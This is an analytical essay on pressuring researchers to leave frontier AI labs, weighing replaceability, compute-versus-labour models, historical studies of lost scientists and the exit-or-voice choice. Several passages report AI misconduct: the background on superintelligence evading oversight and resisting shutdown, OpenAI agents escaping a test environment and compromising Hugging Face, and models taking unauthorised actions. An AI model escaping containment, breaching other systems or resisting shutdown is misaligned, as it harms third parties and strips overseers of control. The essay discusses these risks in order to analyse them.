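# Pressing Researchers to Leave Frontier AI Labs: Effects on AI Risk, and the Alternatives

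## What is the proposal to get researchers to leave AI labs?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. In 2024 the leading ones were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Some people who fear that these companies will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, want their researchers to quit. They argue with researchers privately, offer them other jobs, criticise them and publicly ask them to resign. They hope that a shortage of researchers will delay or prevent the development of dangerous systems.

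Labs make AI models by deep learning. Engineers feed huge quantities of text, images and other data to a network of simple computing units, and an algorithm adjusts the connections between the units when the network makes mistakes. Engineers don't write instructions for the resulting behaviour. Bengio, Clare and colleagues explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this work takes data, specialised labour and computing power ("compute"), and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A campaign to get researchers to leave the labs targets the supply of specialised labour.

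The proposal targets capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, rather than all research at the labs. Safety research is meant to make these systems less likely to do serious harm, or "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", as Casper and Mindermann (2026) put it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Labs employ people to do both, and the two overlap. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and certainly makes it a better product. *Safetywashing* (2024) shows that many safety measures closely track general capability, so a lab can train a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that safety researchers should improve safety faster than they improve capabilities. That test is sensible, but a campaigner who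 wants capabilities researchers to quit has to apply it to particular people's jobs, which is hard.

People who expect catastrophe mostly have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far beyond human level at any cognitive work. Developers do not know how to ensure that such a system would pursue the goals they intend, a problem they call alignment. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might evade oversight and resist shutdown, possibly leaving people with no way to regain control. The worry grows if AI systems take over AI research, because each generation could then build a stronger successor faster than people could check it. Paul Christiano,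 who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects that building superintelligence without better alignment would mean losing control of it permanently, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Nobody can measure how likely this is. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that expert opinion on loss of control varies widely. Some people inside the labs now share the concern. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, though he considers the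 risk from present models low. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and compromised another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

### The argument of 2022

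*What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, was an early and blunt statement of the proposal. LessWrong is a web forum where people have long argued about AI risk. The post's author, who writes there as "lc", knew of no earlier LessWrong post on the subject. "Containment" in the title means holding back the building of dangerous AI, though at least one reader took it to mean confining a running AI system.

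lc starts with Israel and Iran. Israel fears that Iran would use a nuclear weapon against it, and has built missile defences, but doubts that they would stop a nuclear attack. So it also tries to delay the bomb: it gets allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists to defect. Somebody might object that Iran will get the bomb eventually anyway. lc thinks Israeli strategists would be unmoved, since "eventually" is not guaranteed, and even if it were, it might fall after the people now living in Israel have died. And if the bomb really is coming soon, each day without it is still a day that everyone gets to live.

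lc then applies this reasoning to the forum's readers. Many of them believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, would be worse in expectation than an Iranian bomb, whoever built it. Some also see little or no hope in existing safety research. Like Israel, lc argues, these readers have a defence they do not trust, so they should try to delay AGI. The researchers are a place to start because lc sees no good reason to think that building AGI takes less rare talent than building a nuclear weapon. lc wanted this effort to run alongside safety research, and was surprised to find the idea "quasi-taboo" among people who had devoted their lives to preventing an AI catastrophe.

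The claim that every delay has value is easy to accept for someone nearly certain of disaster, because each day of delay gives everyone alive another day. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, that day is worth a tenth as much in expectation, and there is a 90 percent chance that it only postpones whatever good the technology would have done. Delay may still be well worth having at 10 percent, but mainly if somebody uses the time to reduce the risk. The argument as lc made it is therefore strongest for committed pessimists, who were its intended audience. One commenter expected most futures with advanced AI to fall somewhere between wonderful and terrible, and gave that as a valid reason for not accepting the strategy.

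lc also named a condition under which the strategy would fail. In the comments lc conceded that delaying tactics probably would not work once few secrets were left, or once everyone knew that $1 billion to $10 billion would buy AGI. A leading lab would then have nothing left to discover that others needed. In 2022 lc thought the decisive insights were still coming from a handful of teams. Investors now behave as if the route were fairly well known: Casper and Mindermann write that AI investment in 2026 is on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. Investors can be wrong about that, but the spending is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to rest the case on scarce genius.

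The analogy is also weak because Israel does not rely on persuasion. *Israel's Begin Doctrine* (2023) recounts that Israel destroyed nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria, and that Iran learned from those attacks to spread out its facilities and bury the most important ones. In early 2026 Israel and the United States bombed Iran, citing its nuclear programme, according to *The AI Industry's Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit* (2026). States have also targeted scientists, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that this can set a country back when they are hard to replace.

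lc proposed none of that for AI. The post calls for outreach and nonviolent resistance. One commenter still felt the need to ask readers not to physically harm AI researchers, since this would spread misery and probably achieve nothing they would think good. Another pointed out how little a "ragtag amateur effort" has in common with a state's campaign. That objection seems to me too quick as a reason to do nothing, but it does damage the analogy: whatever delay Israel has won came from bombs, sabotage, sanctions and defections together, and the total says nothing about what defections would achieve alone.

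Lawfare observes that AI experts generally work for private companies, whereas nuclear scientists typically work for a state on its weapons programme. An AI researcher can therefore quit at any time and join a competitor soon after.

### The EleutherAI conversation

lc had tried the idea once. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group on Discord, a chat platform, for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept to itself. lc thought the group's record up to 2022 was probably more damaging than OpenAI's. Yet many of its members already agreed that AGI was dangerous.

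lc went into the group's alignment channel and challenged them. They answered with a standard post, probably EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model*, which argues that safety researchers need access to large models and that more than 99 percent of the damage came with the publication of the GPT-3 paper. lc replied that the post made no sense and explained why even a little more time mattered. A polite argument followed, for an hour or so, with Leo Gao, one of the founders, and a couple of others. By the end some members had conceded that an earlier blog post of theirs, on a technique for improving language models, was a bad thing to have published. Some admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing "cool stuff", however dangerous. Soon afterwards, lc says, the group began trying to use its models for actual alignment research.

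lc did not know whether the conversation had helped in the long run, but had a sense that it did. There is not much to go on. Safety research was already a stated purpose of the models, so the group may have been heading that way regardless. lc was both the persuader and the only judge of the result, and does not report that anyone left. The members were also an unusual audience: *EleutherAI* (2022) describes the early ones as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, so few of them had a lab salary to lose. One commenter warned that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's views on alignment, and lc agreed that outreach there would need a different approach. What the episode does establish is modest. People who do capabilities work will sometimes hear a stranger out and concede a point, at least if they accept the premise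 beforehand.

lc wanted an institution to take over from there. It could talk to people more than once, compare different approaches experimentally and help researchers find other careers.

### Kinds of pressure, and where people go

Private argument of this sort can only persuade people who are willing to listen. A job offer can help researchers who already want to leave but have nowhere suitable to go. Governments have made such offers to weapons scientists.

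Moral criticism makes staying less comfortable. The undated post *Do you work at an AI lab?* tells lab staff that their consciences will not forgive them, supplies a resignation letter to copy and offers help in finding a job. It was poorly received. One commenter thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone but still advised staying, because a replacement would probably be almost as good at the work and care far less about the danger. The author then suggested that staff strike or form a union, and demand that their employers drop capabilities research. Other critics of this approach, including some under lc's post, worry about backlash.

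Public appeals reach many researchers at once, along with journalists, legislators and students who have not yet chosen an employer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and urged researchers at the labs to think about what the next few years would feel like. Nolan presents this as a call for them to resign too, but Coxon only asked whether they should keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", which they can do without resigning. Protests, such as pickets outside an office, also depend on publicity, and may affect what the public and politicians think more than what the staff do.

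Where researchers go matters as much as whether they leave. Coxon, a specialist in training models, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, another frontier lab, earlier in the year before quitting the AI industry altogether, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Leavers can also start a company, as the OpenAI staff who left over safety did when they founded Anthropic, according to Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman's *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Others could go into safety research at a university or nonprofit, or into government, where bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute need people who know how the models work. Some leave for unrelated work. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 to write and study poetry, but he was a safety researcher, so his departure did not reduce the number of people working on capabilities.

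lc was clear about this. In the comments lc did not want to persuade anyone doing genuine alignment work at DeepMind to leave, and said the point was to get people out of AGI research altogether, or to turn existing organisations to other work, rather than to get them to quit some specific employer. A campaign has only partial control over that. Someone who recruits for a safety nonprofit settles the destination in advance. Someone who shames a researcher into resigning leaves the choice open, and if a rival lab has a better reputation for safety, it may well be the rival that benefits. The same public appeal could move one reader from capabilities work into government and another from safety work into poetry.

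### What has to be true for it to work

First, the pressure has to cause departures. Some researchers would leave anyway, so the campaign's "counterfactual effect" includes only the resignations that would not have happened without it.

Those departures then have to slow the work or change the lab. How much they slow it depends on replaceability, the share of a leaver's contribution that the lab recovers through new hires, remaining staff or AI systems. Suppose ten capabilities researchers resign during a campaign, but six would have left anyway. Of the other four, one continues the same work at a rival lab, so only three leave frontier work because of the campaign. If the labs recover 80 percent of what those three contributed, the campaign has removed the work of 0.6 of a researcher. If they recover only 20 percent, it has removed the work of 2.4. Even a few departures might change the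 lab, because managers who fear losing more staff could move resources into safety or agree to slow down.

Finally, the side effects must not cancel the gain. If the most worried researchers are the ones who leave, the people still making decisions will be less worried on average. Those who leave may also strengthen a competitor, and their remaining colleagues may stop listening to people who warn about AI. A campaign could therefore cause many resignations, and even some delay, and still leave the world in more danger.

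## Does a lab slow down when researchers leave?

Replaceability determines whether the labs lose the work of 0.6 of a researcher or of 2.4 when three people leave. It depends on what was limiting a lab's research before anyone left. If a lab has money for 500 researchers and far more good applicants than posts, the next applicant gets the job when someone resigns. The lab loses some months to recruiting and training, and the only lasting loss is the difference in ability between the two people. If the lab already has posts it can't fill because few people in the world can do the work, the new vacancy stays empty or the lab hires from a competitor, which then has the gap. Replaceability is therefore higher for a single lab than for the industry as a whole.

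Managers also don't wait for the new hire. If the leaver's project was important, they move people onto it from less important projects, so the lab's least valuable work is what goes undone. The lab keeps the leaver's code, data and experiment logs, but loses whatever the leaver knew and never wrote down, such as why an earlier training run failed or which encouraging result not to trust.

The commenter on *Do you work at an AI lab?* expected replacements to be almost as good as the people who leave. That is probably true of a typical engineer at a lab with many applicants, but it is much less obvious for someone who has spent years deciding which experiments should get a large share of the lab's chips.

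### A simple model

Economists often describe research as the product of two inputs. Here they are compute and research labour:

rate of progress ∝ compute^a × labour^b

The exponent b measures how much a lab's speed depends on research labour. If b is 0.4, a lab that loses 1 percent of its research labour slows by about 0.4 percent. The slowdown is smaller than the loss because the lab keeps its compute, so each remaining researcher gets a little more of it.

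Let f be the share of the lab's research output that the departing researchers supplied, and r the share of their contribution that the lab recovers. The lab then loses a share f(1 − r) of its research labour, and its new pace is (1 − f(1 − r))^b times the old one.

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real campaign, and b is 0.4 in both examples. If the leavers supplied 5 percent of research output and the lab recovers 80 percent of that, it loses 1 percent of its labour and progress slows by 0.4 percent, or about a day and a half a year. If the leavers supplied 30 percent and the lab recovers only 30 percent of that, it loses 21 percent of its labour and progress slows by about 9 percent, or 33 days a year.

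The table gives the days of progress lost per year for these two cases and two in between, at several values of b.

| Leavers' share of output (f) | Share recovered (r) | Labour lost | b = 0.3 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.55 | b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 30% | 3.5% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 30% | 80% | 6% | 7 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 25 | 33 | 44 | 56 |

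Most of the difference between a delay of a day and a half and one of 33 days comes from who leaves. In the second case, the leavers' share is six times as large and the unrecovered part of their work is three and a half times as large, so the loss of labour is 21 times as large. Raising b from 0.3 to 0.7 only slightly more than doubles the delay. For a campaign that wants to slow a lab, the number of resignations therefore matters less than whether the people resigning are productive and hard to replace.

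A few people could in principle supply 30 percent of a lab's output, but outsiders don't know how concentrated output is. Anthropic apparently has some idea. METR, an independent group that assesses what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data in 2026. The material included "attribution of progress to specific staff", according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Those are the data one would want for estimating f, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

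The model also leaves out how long recovery takes. If the lab in the first case recovers nothing for six months and 80 percent afterwards, it loses a little over four days in the first year instead of a day and a half. This larger delay is temporary, so a campaign would need new departures every year to sustain it.

Finally, the formula covers only research progress, but models also improve through larger training runs, which the lab can keep scaling up after researchers leave. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and a third from larger training runs. On his figures, the 33 days would fall to about 22.

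### What happened when universities and firms lost scientists

No one has measured how a wave of resignations affects a frontier lab. The nearest evidence comes from cases where workplaces lost scientists for reasons unrelated to how the research was going. The reason matters because people often leave projects that are already failing, and a simple before-and-after comparison would then make their departure look like the cause of the failure.

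From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome academics from German universities, including roughly one in six physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Departments' losses ranged from nobody to more than half their staff. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared these departments, using data on the three fields at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that the scientists who stayed became less productive after losing colleagues in their own department, even very distinguished ones.

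Whole departments fared worse. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its facilities lowered it by about 0.05. The effect of the bombing was temporary, but the dismissals reduced output for decades, partly because the weakened departments hired weaker scientists.

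A physics department of the 1930s needed very little equipment by the standards of an AI lab, so we can't conclude that people matter four times as much as equipment at a lab today. The government had also driven many of the best possible replacements out of the country, whereas a frontier lab can recruit worldwide and pay very well. I think the finding about hiring could carry over, because if eminent researchers attract other good researchers, a lab that loses them loses more than their own work.

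Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, in *Superstar Extinction* (2010), studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The loss was greater for people who worked on similar ideas than for people who only worked nearby, which fits Waldinger's finding about department colleagues.

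Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin later studied entire research topics in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a star died, collaborators published less on the star's topic, but outsiders published about 8 percent more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and his coauthors suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. Similarly, if a senior researcher at an AI lab has been keeping chips away from an approach that would have worked, the researcher's resignation could speed the lab up.

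Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell come closer to industrial research in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018). They linked American tax records to patents from 1996 to 2012 and identified 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years later, the inventors' former collaborators were earning 4 percent less and producing 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations, than similar people who had not lost a collaborator. The effect came from close-knit teams whose members had learned over the years to work together, experience that even an able new hire doesn't bring.

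This suggests that f should be somewhat higher. If a leaver had five close collaborators of equal ability and each became 15 percent less productive, the lab would lose the equivalent of three-quarters of a researcher on top of the leaver. With Azoulay's figure of 5 to 8 percent, the additional loss would be between a quarter and two-fifths of a researcher.

These figures are probably high for most lab staff. A lab with thousands of employees and a shared body of code is built so that people can take over one another's work, and someone who resigns, unlike someone who dies, can hand theirs over. The patent study also measured the loss to the surviving collaborators, not to their employer, which could give the work to someone else. But the small group that designs and runs a lab's largest training runs may be more like a close-knit team of inventors. The loss could also be larger if a campaign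 took several people from one team in the same month, which none of these studies of deaths examined.

### Is a lab short of chips or people?

The value of b is in dispute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7 for research in general, because pay makes up around 70 percent of research spending. AI research uses more expensive machinery than most research does. Greenblatt's best guess for AI research is 0.55, with 0.45 for compute, and he finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

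For *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves, for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. If those two losses would be equally bad and the exponents add up to one, b is about 0.41. The answers are weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and researchers were judging their own teams, but they are consistent with the 0.4 in the example.

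A fixed exponent also makes an assumption about how easily a lab can substitute one input for the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If companies buy much more compute per employee when its relative price falls, the two inputs are good substitutes.

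In their first version, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. This means that when labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a lab uses 2.58 percent more compute per researcher. Anything above 1 counts as easy substitution. In their second version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the lab's largest models, and that these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

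Resignations slow a lab about as much under the higher elasticity as in the simple model, but the lower elasticity can change the result a lot. Suppose again that a lab loses 21 percent of its labour, and that labour has a weight of 0.4. With an elasticity of 2.58, the lab slows by 8.6 percent, compared with 9 percent in the simple model. With an elasticity of zero, the effect depends on which input was scarce. A lab that had only just enough people for its experiments slows by the full 21 percent. A lab with many more ideas than chips to test them on doesn't slow at all, unless so many people leave that some chips go unused.

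Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their headcounts include staff who do no research, and that they had to assume research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about one year at OpenAI. They warn that if this ratio has changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review from September 2026, still describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

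METR found in its November 2026 investigation that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strongest claims about compute, because adding labour could not have doubled the pace if chips were the only real constraint. He still thinks compute could become the constraint later.

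Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the relevant measure is the compute a lab uses to test ideas, not training compute. A lab whose researchers have become faster has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments. Once he accounts for growth in this compute, AI explains less than half of the speed-up. OpenAI likewise noted in an earlier report, from September, that its researchers were running more experiments than ever but that its available compute had also grown significantly.

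Davidson's point is partly encouraging for someone hoping to slow a lab through resignations, because it means labour still matters. But most of the labour that produced the speed-up was not human. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that a hiring spree may have helped start the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

### When AI does part of the research

A lab's research labour now includes work done by AI systems, which continues when researchers leave. The simplest way to include this in the model is to add AI labour to human labour. If AI supplies half of the effective labour, researchers who did 30 percent of the human work did only 15 percent of the total, so their departure sets the lab back about 16 days instead of 33.

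METR's figures give a rough estimate of AI's share of the labour at Anthropic. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI by itself raised the pace 1.8 times, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 implies that it multiplied effective labour by about 2.9, and so supplies about two-thirds of the total. If Tadepalli is right that AI explains less than half of the speed-up, its share is at most about half. Either way, the assumption that AI supplies half the labour is plausible, at least for Anthropic.

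Anthropic employees gave higher estimates in informal polls, saying the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

OpenAI's November figures show what kind of work its agents can take over. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded without help in 79 percent of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent when writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes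 de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

In an internal survey, OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model, or with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Twenty-seven chose the latest model. A manager who loses a mid-career engineer can now use a model instead of recruiting a replacement, which was not an option a few years ago.

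People disagree about how fast AI is getting better at AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's tests of public models that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, replies that such tests leave out the complications of real work. He points to OpenAI's own records, which show that the length of the tasks agents reliably complete grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on the tests had implied. Records of real work are the better guide to how much a departure slows a lab, and in those records agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that take a person a few hours.

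Simply adding AI labour to human labour can also understate the effect of a departure, because agents may get less done without the researcher who directs them. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the first part of 2026 involved at least one human intervention. If every researcher directs a group of agents and nobody has time to take on another group, the lab also loses the work of a departing researcher's agents. A lab that loses 5 percent of its researchers then loses 5 percent of its total labour, as it would have without AI.

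The true effect is presumably somewhere in between. By October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. People who could take on that many more agents in five months can probably take over a departed colleague's as well. So the halving understates the slowdown today, but it becomes more accurate as agents need less supervision.

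### The people who decide what to try

Automation could also make some people harder to replace. Research consists of different tasks, and doing more of one helps little if another is limiting progress. In the formal model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the tasks are complements, AI can do some of them, and the share that only humans can do shrinks as the technology improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists a shortage of human labour as a possible bottleneck if agents can help with only part of the research process.

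In a hypothetical lab, ten people choose the experiments and 90 carry them out. Each of the ten can direct the work of 20 people, so together they can direct 200. If one resigns, the other nine can still direct 180, which is more than the 90 the lab has, so the resignation barely slows the lab. Now suppose the lab still has all ten, but agents let it carry out the work of 400 people. The ten can direct only half of that, so losing one of them cuts the lab's useful labour by 10 percent. With b at 0.4, that one resignation slows the lab by about 4 percent, or 15 days a year.

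The labs' own accounts give this some support. In its September report, OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and it expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month, and the researchers who worked on its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. Some OpenAI researchers complain that agents lack "research taste", a feel for which questions are worth pursuing, and produce low-quality work that needs close checking. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

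Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. AI agents are good at this kind of work. If this is right, losing a brilliant researcher might deprive the lab of a breakthrough five years from now without much effect on next year's model. Campaigners who expect dangerous systems soon would gain little from that.

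AI may also be acquiring some judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of the model, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This shows the models improving, but because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had chosen badly, it does not show that they have better judgement than its researchers. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in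 ideas for long.

If a lab's progress is limited by rare judgement about which experiments to run, a campaign needs a handful of particular people to leave, and an ordinary engineer's resignation will achieve very little. These people have usually given years to the lab's plans and may be the hardest to persuade. They may also be replaceable. A deputy who has never controlled the lab's chips may choose experiments just as well. Outsiders moved into the fields of star biologists after those biologists died, which suggests that such replacement happens.

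The period in which departures can slow a lab may also be short. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision by March 2028. If it succeeds, and the system can both choose and run experiments, even a chief scientist's resignation would do little to slow the lab.

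## Should staff who worry about AI risk leave or stay?

A resignation changes who is left at a lab, even if it hardly slows the lab down. Warnings about catastrophe mostly persuade people who already take the danger seriously, so if a campaign relies on such warnings, the people who quit will come from the lab's most cautious staff.

Suppose a lab has 100 staff and 20 are worried about AI risk. Ten of the 20 leave, and the lab replaces them from a pool of applicants in which one in ten is worried. The new hires include one worried person, so the lab now has 11 worried staff instead of 20. The lab's average outlook changes because the people who left differ from the rest, which is called a selection effect.

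Most of the change comes from who leaves rather than from the applicants' views. If half the applicants were worried, the lab would end up with 15 worried staff, still well short of 20. If it hired nobody, ten of its remaining 90 staff would be worried, which is again 11 percent. But if the ten leavers were a cross-section of the staff, only two of them would be worried, and the lab would finish with 19 worried staff. An employer who attracts lab researchers with interesting work therefore changes the mix of views at the lab less than a campaigner who appeals to their fears.

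If half of the worried staff leave each year on the same terms, and nobody else leaves, the number of worried staff falls from 20 to 11 after the first year, 6 after the second, and about 3 after the third.

### When the lab's outlook matters

Some engineers make training code run faster but have no influence on the lab's decisions. When one of them leaves, the effect depends only on how easily the lab can replace them.

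Other staff help decide whether a test result is alarming, whether a model is ready for release or which projects get chips. One dissenter can make a difference in these decisions. If a lab picks five of its 100 staff at random to review a release, the chance that at least one of the five is worried is 68 percent if the lab has 20 worried staff and 45 percent if it has 11. But managers don't pick reviewers at random, and they can leave out worried staff.

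This loss can easily be as large as the gain from slowing the lab. Suppose the ten leavers supplied a tenth of research output and the lab recovers 80 percent of it. With the exponent of 0.4 used earlier, the lab slows by about three days a year. Suppose also that 20 worried staff would have had a 30 percent chance of getting managers to stop training for a month that year, while 11 have a 20 percent chance. The departures then reduce the expected delay from such a pause by three days, so the campaign produces no net delay. These chances are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. If worried staff have no influence, nothing offsets the three-day slowdown.

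### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave this choice its usual names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad even though customers could send their goods by lorry. Hirschman thought the lorries had made things worse, because the customers who cared most about good service, and who would otherwise have complained loudest, switched to them. Since the railway had public funding, losing their business did it little financial harm.

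A lab with many applicants is in a similar position, and the researchers most critical of it can easily find other work. If they all leave, managers can replace most of the lost labour and will hear fewer complaints.

Being able to leave gives staff some of their influence within a lab, because a manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who might leave than to one who never will. This is one argument for 80,000 Hours' advice that lab staff should always be ready to quit, by having savings and keeping friends outside the company.

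Hirschman also noticed that when an organisation harms everybody, leaving doesn't protect a member from the harm, so they may feel more obliged to stay and prevent the worst as the organisation deteriorates. A researcher who quits a lab is still exposed to the risks from its models. But anyone who stays because the lab is dangerous could keep giving that reason however dangerous it became. Researchers can partly guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave.

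OpenAI's recent history looks at first like the railway's. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within months. That May, OpenAI had closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. The Next Web reports that the AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that OpenAI disbanded Superalignment's successor in February 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes that break-up, which came in the summer of 2026.

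The order of events doesn't fit that reading well, though. Jan Leike, who had co-led Superalignment, said that his team had been struggling to get compute and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He left after trying and failing to change the company from inside. When the board tried to remove chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return. Leike and at least three other safety-minded employees apparently did not sign. The worried staff were a small minority even before they left.

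### The case for staying

Staff at a lab can work with its newest models, more compute and better-informed colleagues. 80,000 Hours thinks this makes some safety, security and policy jobs there among the most useful anywhere, even at a company that is making the world more dangerous overall. Its guide, last substantially revised in August 2024, still gives the overall recommendation "it's complicated".

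In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders roughly estimate how much more insiders know than outsiders. Buck, a safety researcher outside the labs who talks to their staff all the time, guesses that a lab job would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Lab employees he asked gave similar answers. The advantage is mostly in knowing how companies train models to behave well and whether their managers can be trusted. An outsider without his contacts would learn more from a lab job. He also expects the advantage to grow if AI starts to speed up research and the leading company keeps its best models to itself.

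Staff can also influence policy. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which requires stricter safeguards for more powerful models, and 80,000 Hours believes this prompted OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response. The letter's influence is hard to judge because both companies were also investigating models that had taken unauthorised actions, and both were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

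Even a few concerned employees may be useful. *Ten people on the inside* imagines a company that doesn't take the risk of misaligned AI seriously but employs ten people who do, and concludes that they could reduce the danger substantially if they were thoughtful. They would have to choose safety measures that needed so few resources and caused so little disruption that the company would find it easier to let them continue than to fire them. People with inside knowledge of large AI companies object that almost any useful measure would disrupt other employees' work. One sceptic guessed that ten safety researchers among 1,000 would get about 0.3 percent of the company's compute, less than their share of the headcount, but thought that even this would allow some useful work.

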